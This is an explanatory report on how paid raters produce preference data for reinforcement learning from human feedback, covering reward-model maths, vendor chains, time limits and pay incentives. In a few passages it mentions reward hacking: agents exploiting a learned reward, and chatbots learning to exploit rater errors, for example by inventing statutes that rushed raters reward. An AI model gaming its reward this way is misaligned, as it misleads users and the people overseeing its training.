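# Time limits, pay and incentives of the raters who produce AI preference data

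## From a paid comparison to a reward model

Preference data records people's choices between answers from an AI system. To collect it, an AI lab such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has its chatbot write two answers to the same prompt and pays a person, called a rater, to say which is better. This task is called a preference comparison. Raters usually work for a data vendor, which recruits, pays and manages them and sells their judgments to labs. The lab uses a large number of these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which ones raters would prefer. The lab then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

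Raters are paid, work under time limits, and follow guidelines that someone else wrote. These conditions restrict what they can check before choosing a response, and the reward model learns from little besides that choice.

### One comparison

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long a landlord may keep a deposit after a tenancy ends. The lab samples two answers by running the model twice on the same prompt. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Answer A is long, names a statute and gives an exact number of days. Answer B is short, gives a range and suggests checking the local rules. The vendor's software shows both to a rater, who picks A. The lab receives a row of data containing the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice.

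*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described an early version of this procedure for video games and simulated robots. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equal or say that they could not compare them. The researchers recorded a preference with all the weight on the chosen clip and a tie with the weight split evenly. They left pairs that the rater could not compare out of the database.

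A row like this records which answer the rater preferred, but not why. The rater in the deposit example may have looked up the statute or may simply have liked an answer that named one, and the row would be the same either way. A lab can store the time taken or a written comment with the row, but the standard training formula uses neither.

### From choices to scores

The reward model is a neural network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, written here as r. To fit these numbers to the raters' choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for working out scores from the results of pairwise contests:

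P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives a form that is easier to read:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If A scores 1 point more than B, the exponential term is about 0.37, so the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time (1 divided by 1.37). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a score can be interpreted only relative to other scores.

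Training starts with more or less arbitrary scores and corrects them one comparison at a time. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Choosing B, the less likely choice, also changes the scores about 2.7 times as much. To allow for error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 73% to about 71%.

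If 73 of every 100 raters choose A over B, the fitted gap between their scores settles near 1. The gap would be the same whether A was slightly better and most raters could tell, or A was wrong and 73 in 100 liked its length. The score predicts what raters will choose, and it measures quality only to the extent that their choices reflect quality.

### Training the chatbot on the score

Once the reward model exists, the lab no longer needs a person for every judgment. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. If answers that name a statute tend to score well, for example, the chatbot will name more statutes.

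Reward models are attractive because they need relatively few human judgments. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment. But each rater's choice then stands in for many judgments that nobody makes, so a habit that raters share can spread well beyond the prompts they saw.

In those experiments, people kept comparing new clips while the agent trained, and the researchers found that this stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Fresh comparisons help when the reward model has misjudged what raters want. They help much less when the raters are mistaken, since they will make the same mistake about the new answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes among the disputed points about RLHF the possibility that a system may learn to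 exploit errors in human judgment. It also notes renewed interest in methods that train a language model directly on human feedback, with no separate reward model. Those methods still depend on what the rater chose.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour even if they cannot demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Their contractors needed only three to five seconds on average to compare two clips. The deposit question is a poor fit for this method because raters cannot tell a wrong number of days from a right one just by looking at the answer.

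### Lab, vendor, subcontractor, rater

Several companies can stand between the lab and the rater. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) traces one such chain. Google contracts with GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. In May 2025 GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters on Google's AI products, down from 1,800 in January. When it could not hire fast enough in 2023, it turned to staffing agencies, so some raters had both an agency and GlobalLogic between them and the Google engineers whose work they supported. Google does not publish the size of this workforce. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated that it might reach 12,000 people at seven to ten contractors.

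Google told Fraizer that the raters are employees of Hitachi and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions, even though Google decides what they work on. US labour law has not settled the matter. In January 2025 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of a different group of contractors, and in April a court nullified the decision.

A firm's place in the chain can change. Mercor, now one of the largest vendors, once recruited programmers for another vendor, Scale AI, which wanted a thousand of them to produce training data. According to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, the recruits complained of missed pay, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to bypass Scale.

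In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) presented the funding as a step from serving labs towards serving businesses of every kind. Mercor had also lost Meta as a client that year because of a security breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) named Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing alongside Mercor as recruiters of bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), an October feature on highly paid training work, listed Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. DataAnnotation is Surge AI's work platform, so the list includes one company twice, and a rater may know an employer only by the platform's name.

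Smaller vendors are raising money too. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* covers a Chinese counterpart with only $30 million in orders. These sums show how much investors expect labs to spend on human data of all sorts, with no separate figure for preference comparisons.

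Raters see the prompt, the answers and the instructions, but seldom learn what became of their judgments. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, many of them at Mercor, for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza (2026) found that projects carry code names and that managers refer to the lab only as "the client". Raters who work out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. The GlobalLogic raters, however, know that they work on Google's products.

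Vendors see more, but a senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that the labs keep vendors in the dark and that vendors "inevitably keep the contributors in the dark" as a result. Dzieza describes a stop-and-start cycle. A lab finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a vendor for data from chemists. The vendor delivers a batch, and work stops while the lab tests how the batch affects the model. The lab may then ask for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task longer, the vendor's original cost estimate is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or presses raters to work faster. A lab's change to the specification can therefore lead to a shorter time limit for raters, even if nobody at the lab asked for hurried work.

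The lab receives the finished data and is the only party that sees how it affects a model. It is hard to establish how much the lab knows about the raters' working conditions, which depends on what the vendor records and passes on. Those records can be wrong, since some Mercor workers told Dzieza they switched off the time tracker and worked unpaid to stay within their targets.

Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argued to Dzieza that secrecy also has a commercial use, because raters who cannot prove what they have done cannot ask to be paid for their experience. Labs also have an obvious motive to hide their models' weaknesses from competitors. Either way, a rater who thinks a guideline is mistaken has no direct way to tell the people who wrote it.

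### Ratings for training and ratings for evaluation

The lab could also have used the deposit comparison to test a new version of its chatbot against the old one. It would take one answer from each version, show raters the pair and count the wins. The rater's screen might look the same as before, but the result would go into a report and wouldn't directly change any model.

Raters' mistakes have different effects in evaluation and training. If raters fall for an invented statute during an evaluation, the lab gets a misleading win rate and may release the wrong version. The same mistake in training data teaches the reward model to give credit for invented statutes, and the chatbot learns to produce them. Some ratings are used to test the reward model itself. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of their comparisons (a fraction 1/e) from each reward predictor to test how well it predicted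 choices it had not trained on.

Press reports often don't distinguish between evaluating a model and producing data to train it. Fortune (2026) described Mercor contractors who grade an AI system's financial memos and legal briefs against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and added that this lets the AI learn how people make decisions. Such grading could be an evaluation, a source of training data or both. The vendors have little reason to separate the two uses, since they sell to both markets. Foody writes that Mercor uses the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure in its work for labs and for enterprises. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, lists RLHF, model evaluation and rubric writing as distinct parts of Mercor's business.

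Raters often can't tell what their scores are used for. One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, judged conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, on points such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. Such a task doesn't show how the scores will be used. An account of rushed or careless rating is therefore evidence about training data only if someone who knows the project's purpose has confirmed that the ratings were used for training.

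### Human comparisons in 2026

Human grading did much to make the first popular chatbots usable. By early 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry worried that it had reached a limit, because it produced chatbots that were good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can test whether code compiles and prints the right output. Training on automatically checkable rewards like these doesn't require a rater to judge each attempt, and a confident tone doesn't raise the reward.

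Few other jobs come with such a test, so labs have been paying professionals to write rubrics. For the deposit question, a lawyer might require that the answer give the correct number of days for the tenant's state, mention the exceptions and cite a real law. A person or another model can then score any answer item by item. Katya's first project combined prompts, ideal answers and such rubrics, and each task took several hours. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Foody claims that labs need rubrics more than raw text. He has an interest in saying so because he sells rubrics, but Dzieza's interviews with the people who write them also suggest this.

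Rubrics move human judgment to an earlier stage, where an expert decides what should count. Vendors then pay other people to grade the rubrics. They become harder to produce as models improve, because labs sometimes want rubrics only for prompts that their model still fails. A linguist who had been submitting three or four a week told Dzieza that by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one.

AI-generated labels replace the rater more directly. A model reads the two answers, usually with some written principles, and picks one. The resulting row has the same form as a human one, so the Bradley-Terry formula works identically on human and AI labels. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model made the comparisons about harmlessness while people still made those about helpfulness. AI labels are cheap and unaffected by fatigue, but if the labelling model itself learned from hurried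 human choices, it may repeat their errors at a much larger scale.

Human comparisons remain useful for qualities such as tone and clarity, which have no test and which a checklist captures poorly. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes AI companies hiring people for what is in effect editorial work, judging whether text is clear, accurate and well structured. A reader can judge clarity from the page but usually has to check other sources to judge accuracy. Contrary Research still lists RLHF among the services that Mercor provides to labs, which shows continuing demand but not how much RLHF contributes to any one model.

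Labs do not routinely disclose how many human comparisons they used for their current models, what share of labels came from AI, how long raters had for each comparison or which vendors supplied the raters. Raters also sign confidentiality agreements, and one Mercor contract allows them to describe their projects only in broad generalities. Outsiders therefore depend on research papers, many of them several years old, that report their own labelling, and on raters who risk their jobs by talking to reporters.

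## How much time raters get for each comparison

In published research, raters have spent from three seconds to about ten minutes on a single comparison. Commercial projects have set limits of up to half an hour. Much of the difference comes from how much raters have to watch or read. Research papers usually give the time raters took, while raters at data vendors more often describe the longest time they could take without a penalty. A rater may finish well inside a 15-minute limit, so a limit doesn't show how long the average comparison takes.

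### Times from research projects

Contractors in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. They read one or two sentences about the task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. When the researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips, they made 900 comparisons in under an hour, an average of less than four seconds each.

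The researchers also noticed that judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length for longer clips. Cutting a clip that was already very short saved little time, because raters still needed a while to work out what was happening. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which the time was still roughly proportional to length. Judging time probably follows a similar pattern for written answers, because a rater has to understand the prompt however short the answers are, and every extra paragraph adds reading time.

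Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours, which at the US minimum wage cost about $36, or 0.7 cents a label. The computing for the same experiment took about a day and cost about $25. Since the two costs were already similar, the researchers saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further. At the same wage, a 15-minute comparison would cost about $1.80, or 250 times as much as an Atari label, so a company that buys judgments about long texts has a much stronger reason to care how long each one takes.

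In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated rating times for a task closer to judging a chatbot's answers. They trained a model at OpenAI to summarise novels by splitting each book into passages, summarising each passage, and then summarising the summaries until only one remained. Raters compared pairs of summaries at each stage. For passages from the book itself, Wu and colleagues estimated 2.5 minutes to read the passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries, or 4 minutes for a single comparison.

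Most of that time went on reading, so they typically had each rater make three comparisons per passage, using three summaries. The rater then read the passage only once:

(2.5 + 3 × 1.5) / 3 = 2.3 minutes per comparison

In practice the raters were even faster, at 1.8 minutes. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because three comparisons involved only three summaries, and raters saved time processing each one. The third comparison also adds less information than the other two, since a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will normally prefer A to C. Three summaries can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking provides at most 2.58 bits of information, while three unrelated choices could provide 3 bits.

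Sharing a passage also makes the judgments more correlated, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A rater who misunderstands the passage may get all three comparisons wrong. The figure of 1.8 minutes is at the low end for this project. Across its stages, a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, or roughly three to five minutes per comparison.

Splitting up the books saved far more time than sharing passages. Raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a full book, so Wu and colleagues had them judge each summary only against the text the model had summarised. At later stages that text consisted of other summaries, and raters who followed the rule could not catch a mistake that an earlier summary had introduced. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the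 model had seen only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A rater with the same passage would have had no better evidence than the model.

These raters were paid by the hour, so they did not lose money by spending longer on a difficult passage. Some other research comparisons took longer. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, raters compared answers with quoted sources and needed about ten minutes for each comparison. Some published rates don't show how long a comparison took. Scale AI produced about 5,000 labels an hour for OpenAI, but with many people working at once.

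### Timers on commercial work

Most public accounts of commercial time limits concern Google, whose raters have been unusually willing to talk. The shortest limit appears in Alba (2023), *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, a Bloomberg article about the raters of Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. According to documents that Bloomberg saw, raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Six contract workers said that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the previous year. They judged answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, without specific expertise in them. One of the six, Ed Stackhouse of the vendor Appen, had written to Congress in May 2023 that the required speed could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

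Two years later, raters who worked on Google's products through GlobalLogic told The Guardian that their time limit for answers of about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Other accounts from GlobalLogic gave a limit of ten minutes. In *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann highlighted a rater from The Guardian's investigation who was under pressure to work faster on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She said she had pictured someone sitting in a car after the diagnosis, searching for the text she was editing.

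*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the campaign group TechEquity, reports five-minute limits. A worker at Digitive, a contractor for GlobalLogic, described checking facts all day with five minutes for each task and close monitoring of her times. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's work platform, had worked on projects that averaged five minutes per task. One task was to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

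Search raters have the same complaint. One wrote in Fortune (2024) that she had a few minutes to label a search result as good or poor, and that this was too little time.

These figures don't show a trend, since the three-minute limit is the oldest and the tasks differ. Auditing may mean looking at one answer at a time, so three minutes was not necessarily the limit for comparing two. According to Fraizer, some GlobalLogic raters also rewrote answers and drafted instructions, so a 15-minute timer may have covered more than choosing the better answer. The cut from 30 to 15 minutes is more informative because it happened within one rater's job. The three-minute limit is the best documented, since Bloomberg saw the instructions, while the other figures depend on what workers remembered or chose to tell.

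Responding to the 2023 press investigation, Google told Alba that it collects ratings on a sliding scale to get more precise feedback "to improve these models", but that the ratings "don't directly impact the output". Responding to the 2025 investigation, it said in a statement quoted by Tangermann that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work and does not directly affect its algorithms or models.

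The word "directly" leaves open whether the ratings were used for training. In RLHF, ratings affect the chatbot only through the reward model, so a company could train on them and still call their effect indirect. The 2025 statement fits evaluation better than training. Neither statement shows how Google used any particular timed task.

Google also said in 2023 that some of the workers who worried about accuracy might have been rating tone or presentation. Three minutes may be enough to judge whether an answer is polite, but the instructions in Alba's article also told raters to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, using a quick web search if necessary.

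### Setting and enforcing a time target

Many raters work to an average estimated time, or AET, the time a vendor or its client assigns to a task. Workers describe in some detail what happens when they exceed it, but they know much less about how vendors and clients set it. One GlobalLogic contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers often knew an AET was wrong, but that raters got no clarification until they were halfway through the task.

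Competition between vendors is one reason raters are pressed to work faster. A Digitive worker recalled a meeting at which the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the firm did not have the project yet. This suggests the firm was using its raters' speed to win the contract. The account doesn't show who chose the target, since the man could have worked for Google or for a vendor. Google told Alba that its suppliers decide the hours and tasks.

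An average is a poor time limit for a single task, even when the vendor has estimated it correctly. If nine tasks in a queue need 4 minutes each and the tenth needs 14, the average is 5 minutes, but a rater who does the tenth task properly overruns by 9. If the vendor pays the full AET for every task, the rater gets 50 minutes' pay for 50 minutes' work. If it pays only for the time taken up to the AET, the rater gets 41 minutes' pay and loses the other 9 on the task that needs the most checking.

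A worker at the vendor Telus inferred, but was not certain, that raters on RatersHub, the platform where Google's raters do their tasks, are paid only for the time allotted to each task. The worker might have five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, although the video could last three hours. If the worker spent ten minutes on it, they would be paid for five.

Some projects on Outlier were harsher. The former Outlier worker said that raters who ran over a task's one-hour limit were paid nothing for it. In another project, raters had two hours to make an AI model fail, and they also went unpaid if they didn't succeed in time. A rater with two minutes left on a one-hour task has a strong reason to submit whatever is ready instead of checking it again, because running over could cost them an hour's pay.

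Other systems pass an overdue task to someone else. In *digital boss*, a blog post from November, Salomons (2026) describes this in a job that included matching images, reviewing AI output and writing prompts. Software calculated his performance from the time he took, and a few extra seconds counted as a failure even if they improved the result. He does not name the vendor or give the limits in minutes.

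Raters who repeatedly run over time may also lose access to work. In an Alphabet Workers Union press release, a rater said that an automated system could lock the account of anyone who took too long, and that it might be days or weeks before they could earn again. Raters could release a task if its time was too short, but releasing too many could also lock them out. Stackhouse told Alba that an AI system flagged raters for taking their time. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews, while Appen did not respond to Bloomberg. The rater in the press release had also written to Congress and was probably Stackhouse, so the two accounts may not be independent.

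Releasing tasks could also affect the data. If careful raters hand back the comparisons they can't check in time, the hardest comparisons would go to less cautious raters who are willing to answer faster. How often this happens depends on the project, because some vendors may allow few releases or send difficult tasks to specialists.

Raters who rush to meet an AET could also make later AETs shorter, if the vendor recalculates them from recorded times. Raters who switch off the time tracker, as some at Mercor did, would have the same effect. None of the workers' accounts confirms that vendors do this. The GlobalLogic contractor did describe wondering whether she was in the middle of the pack or leading it, which at least suggests that raters expected managers to compare their times.

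### How common the complaint is

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents, or about 110 people, had to meet AETs. More than half of this group felt that AETs were often too short for them to complete a task accurately. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week.

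The union tested the questionnaire on its own members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. People with a grievance were probably more likely to see the survey and answer it, and a union that campaigns for better conditions has an interest in the result. If half of the respondents find AETs too short, but such people were k times as likely to respond as other raters, their true share among all raters with AETs is 1/(k + 1). That share would be a third if they were twice as likely to respond, and a quarter if they were three times as likely.

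The survey may also have missed some people with complaints. Many data workers have signed confidentiality agreements, and some who were too slow for the work will have left it. Missing these people would make the survey understate the problem. This effect is probably weaker than that of recruiting through union and worker networks, but nobody has measured either.

The respondents also worked for 28 vendors in jobs that included search rating, writing, internet safety evaluation and AI training, so the result is not specific to preference comparisons. Inexperience may explain part of it, since the median respondent had been with the current employer for one year, and 36% of respondents called their training ineffective. In a five-minute task, a rater who has to work out confusing instructions has less time left to judge than a practised colleague. The cause may matter little to the lab, because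 the rushed judgment goes into the data either way.

The survey is good evidence that AETs interfere with careful work at several large vendors. Its percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole workforce, and it did not test whether the respondents' ratings were less accurate.

### A time budget for two 500-word answers

Some time limits are so short that raters have to skip part of the work. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for silent reading, a rater needs 4 minutes and 10 seconds to read two 500-word answers once. If the answers contain 20 factual claims between them, the rater needs more time to check those claims.

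The rater may not need to check all 20 claims. If both answers give the same wrong date, the mistake does little to decide which is better. The last column of the table therefore shows the case where the rater can identify six claims that matter to the choice and checks only those.

| Time limit | Left after reading | Per claim, checking all 20 | Per claim, checking 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 min 50 s | 78 s | 4 min 18 s |
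| 15 minutes | 10 min 50 s | 32 s | 1 min 48 s |
| 10 minutes | 5 min 50 s | 18 s | 58 s |
| 5 minutes | 50 s | 2.5 s | 8 s |
| 3 minutes | Reading unfinished | None | None |

For even a simple search, the rater has to type a query, open a page and find the right line. If this takes a minute, a 15-minute limit allows about ten searches and a 5-minute limit allows none. If exactly one of the 20 claims is false and nothing about it looks suspicious, a rater who checks ten at random has a 50% chance of checking the false one. Legal claims take longer. For the deposit question, the rater would have to find the statute, confirm that it applies in the tenant's state and read the exceptions. At four minutes per claim, the 15-minute limit would allow two such checks.

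These figures overstate the time available to check each claim, because they include the time raters spend reading the instructions, choosing an answer and writing a justification. If those steps took only 30 seconds in total, a rater with a 5-minute limit would have one second left per claim. In other ways, the figures make the time limits look too tight. Raters can skim, and a lawyer may recognise a false statement about tenancy law without looking anything up. Raters can also reject an answer without checking any facts if it has an obvious flaw, such as answering a different question.

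Raters also have more time to check claims when a task has only one answer. Reading a 500-word answer takes about 2 minutes, which would leave a rater with ten claims to check about 17 seconds for each under a 5-minute limit and 5 seconds under a 3-minute limit. If the 3-minute deadline in Bloomberg's documents applied to single answers of this length, raters could finish reading but could hardly have looked anything up.

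The length of the answers matters as much as the time limit. Two 100-word answers with four claims between them take 50 seconds to read, so a 5-minute limit leaves about a minute to check each claim. Two 500-word answers with 20 claims between them take 250 seconds to read, so the same limit leaves 2.5 seconds per claim. A vendor that sets an AET while a model is writing short answers would have to raise it when the model starts writing long ones, or raters will stop checking claims.

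## How raters are paid and what extra checking costs them

A time limit matters to raters mainly because exceeding it can affect their pay. If a rater stops to look up a statute, a comparison that should take 5 minutes may take 10. Under some contracts the rater then earns twice as much for that comparison, under others the same amount, and under a few nothing.

### Who pays for a slow comparison

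Suppose a vendor budgets $2 for each comparison and expects it to take 5 minutes, which comes to $24 an hour. The table shows what the rater would earn for one comparison under five pay rules, with the equivalent hourly rate in brackets.

| Pay rule | Takes 2.5 minutes | Takes 5 minutes | Takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $1 ($24) | $2 ($24) | $4 ($24) |
| Piece rate | $2 ($48) | $2 ($24) | $2 ($12) |
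| Hourly pay, capped at 5 minutes | $1 ($24) | $2 ($24) | $2 ($12) |
| Hourly pay, halved after 5 minutes | $1 ($24) | $2 ($24) | $3 ($18) |
| Hourly pay, nothing if late | $1 ($24) | $2 ($24) | $0 |

With plain hourly pay, the vendor or its client pays for a slow comparison, and the rater can look things up without losing money. But hourly workers aren't always paid for all their time. At Mercor, a program called Insightful tracked the working time of Chris, a television writer, to the second. Dzieza reports that time classed as unproductive could be deducted from a worker's pay, and that a few minutes without typing brought up a question about whether the person had been working. Reading a long answer takes little typing, so such a program may register a careful reader as idle.

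Raters paid a fixed amount per comparison earn less per hour on slow comparisons and more on quick ones. Capped hourly pay is worse for them, because they aren't paid for time beyond the cap, and the vendor or client keeps the savings when they finish early.

Outlier has combined several of these rules. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. When time ran out, Outlier's raters could abandon the task or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects those who continued got nothing if they missed a second deadline. A US teacher described spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. She fixed one but could not find the other before time ran out, and faced no pay for the task.

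Vendors can also add bonuses. A rater who earns $12 an hour plus $1 per comparison makes $24 an hour at 5 minutes per comparison and $18 at 10 minutes, so slower work lowers the rater's hourly pay and raises the vendor's cost per comparison. A bonus for working a certain number of hours a week rewards availability without changing the incentive to work quickly. A quality bonus would reward checking directly if the vendor could recognise a correct choice. Some vendors try to do this with gold questions, which are tasks whose answers they already know.

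### The price of a careful comparison

Under a piece rate, a rater earns 60 × p / t dollars an hour, where p is the payment in dollars and t is the time in minutes for each comparison. At $2 per comparison, a rater earns $24 an hour by spending 5 minutes on each and $12 by spending 10, so taking twice as long halves the hourly wage. At $0.25 per comparison, the rate in the research project AlpacaFarm, a rater must finish one a minute to earn $15 an hour. Reading two 500-word answers takes over four minutes, so a rater paid $0.25 to compare them would earn $3.60 an hour even without checking anything.

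How much pay a rater loses by checking longer depends on whether another task is waiting. A rater who gets only ten comparisons a day can spend 10 minutes on each instead of 5 and lose 50 minutes of free time but no pay. The pressure to work fast is much greater when raters share a queue. On one of Katya's projects at Mercor, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and the raters dropped whatever they were doing and raced until the bar showing the remaining tasks reached zero. If a queue like that pays piece rates, careful raters lose work to faster colleagues.

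Raters may still check more carefully if mistakes could cost them more in earnings than the extra time does. Suppose five extra minutes of checking lower the chance of a wrong choice by 20 percentage points, and the vendor reviews 5% of comparisons. The extra checking then prevents about one detected mistake per 100 comparisons. At $2 in lost earnings per comparison, the rater gives up $200 to prevent it. Losing the $2 fee for a bad comparison is far too small a penalty to justify that, but losing the account could be large enough, since $200 is a little over eight hours' pay at $24 an hour.

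Raising the piece rate doesn't solve the problem, because it also raises what the rater loses by checking. At $4 a comparison the rater earns more, but five minutes of checking costs $4 in lost earnings instead of $2. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found something similar among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), they report that higher pay led people to do more work but not more accurate work.

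### Speed, care and the economics of incentives

The best-known evidence that piece rates raise output comes from the economist Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000). He studied Safelite Glass, a US company that moved its car windscreen installers from hourly pay to piece rates, with a guaranteed minimum, in 1994 and 1995. Output per worker rose by 44%. Lazear attributed about half of the increase to the same people working faster, and much of the rest to the company attracting and keeping faster workers.

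Both effects could occur among raters. People who don't mind choosing quickly earn more under a piece rate and have more reason to stay, so the workforce may become less careful even if nobody changes how they work.

Safelite also had a protection against bad work that data vendors mostly lack. A badly fitted windscreen tends to break soon, and the company knew who had fitted it. The installer had to replace it unpaid and pay for the new glass. A wrong preference comparison has no such visible result because it goes into a large dataset. If a lab later finds a fault in its model, it can rarely trace the fault to one rater. Lazear's result is still good evidence that piece rates would make raters faster, but his evidence on quality doesn't apply to them.

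In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom model a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong pay incentives for the measured tasks lead the worker to neglect the others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. An employer can easily count a rater's finished comparisons but can't easily measure the care taken over each one.

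If the employer can measure only one of two tasks and the worker doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best payment per unit of the measured task is:

payment = B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

B1 is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, and B2 is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. C12 / C22, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose one more comparison is worth $3 to the lab, but the rater does 4 minutes less checking to fit it in. If each of those minutes is worth 50 cents to the lab, the best piece rate is $1. If each is worth 75 cents, the best piece rate is zero and the lab should pay by the hour. The piece rate should be even lower for a worker who dislikes risk, because the amount they finish depends partly on luck.

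Hourly pay removes the penalty for checking but doesn't reward it. A rater on $24 an hour earns the same for looking up a statute as for guessing and then sitting idle. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat pay assumes that people will do some work without being paid extra for it. Applied to raters, this means that those who want to get the answer right will check when doing so doesn't reduce their pay. The success of hourly pay therefore depends on whom the vendor hires.

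Mercor combined hourly pay with time targets, so the hurried work that raters describe there doesn't show that hourly pay fails. Chris would see someone mention in the project's chat that a difficult task had run over time, and the next day that person would be gone. An hourly rater who expects to lose the job for being slow has much the same reason to hurry as one paid per task.

### What the client pays and what the rater gets

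In its guide for companies that buy human data, Mercor recommends hourly pay over payment per task, at least at the start of a project. According to the guide, raters paid per task take shortcuts, rush through the instructions and skip difficult tasks for easy ones, which distorts the mix of data. A per-task price also takes weeks to negotiate, because the vendor has to estimate how long the task takes and how many reviews it needs. When the instructions change, probably within a month, the two sides have to set a new price.

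This is a vendor's view, and the guide offers no measurements to support it. Mercor also has a financial interest in the advice. Under its cost-plus contracts, Mercor and the client agree on the rater's pay and Mercor adds a fixed percentage, so it earns more when raters earn more or work longer. Mercor acknowledges in the guide that a vendor with such contracts may recommend overqualified people. Still, the guide's account of piece rates agrees with the economic theory and with what raters say about rushing.

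A client may pay a vendor on a different basis from the one the vendor uses to pay its raters. Suppose a lab pays a vendor $4 per comparison, and the vendor pays its raters $24 an hour. The vendor keeps $2 if a comparison takes 5 minutes and nothing if it takes 10, before any other costs. The rater loses nothing directly by working slowly, but the vendor has a strong reason to set a tight AET and dismiss raters who exceed it.

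Under a cost-plus contract with a 25% fee, the same comparison costs the lab $2.50 if it takes 5 minutes and $5 if it takes 10. The vendor's fee rises from 50 cents to $1, so the vendor earns more when raters work slowly, and the lab may insist on limits. In its guide, Mercor suggests watching each rater's speed, managing "obvious outliers" and, if necessary, setting a maximum paid time per task, though it acknowledges that such a cap discourages raters from taking complex tasks. A lab that chooses hourly pay to get careful work could lose much of the benefit by adding a cap.

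### Advertised rates in December 2026

The most detailed public figures on pay come from AITraining.jobs, a site that collects vendors' job adverts and may earn a commission when readers sign up with a vendor. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. Rates typically ran from $35 to $150.

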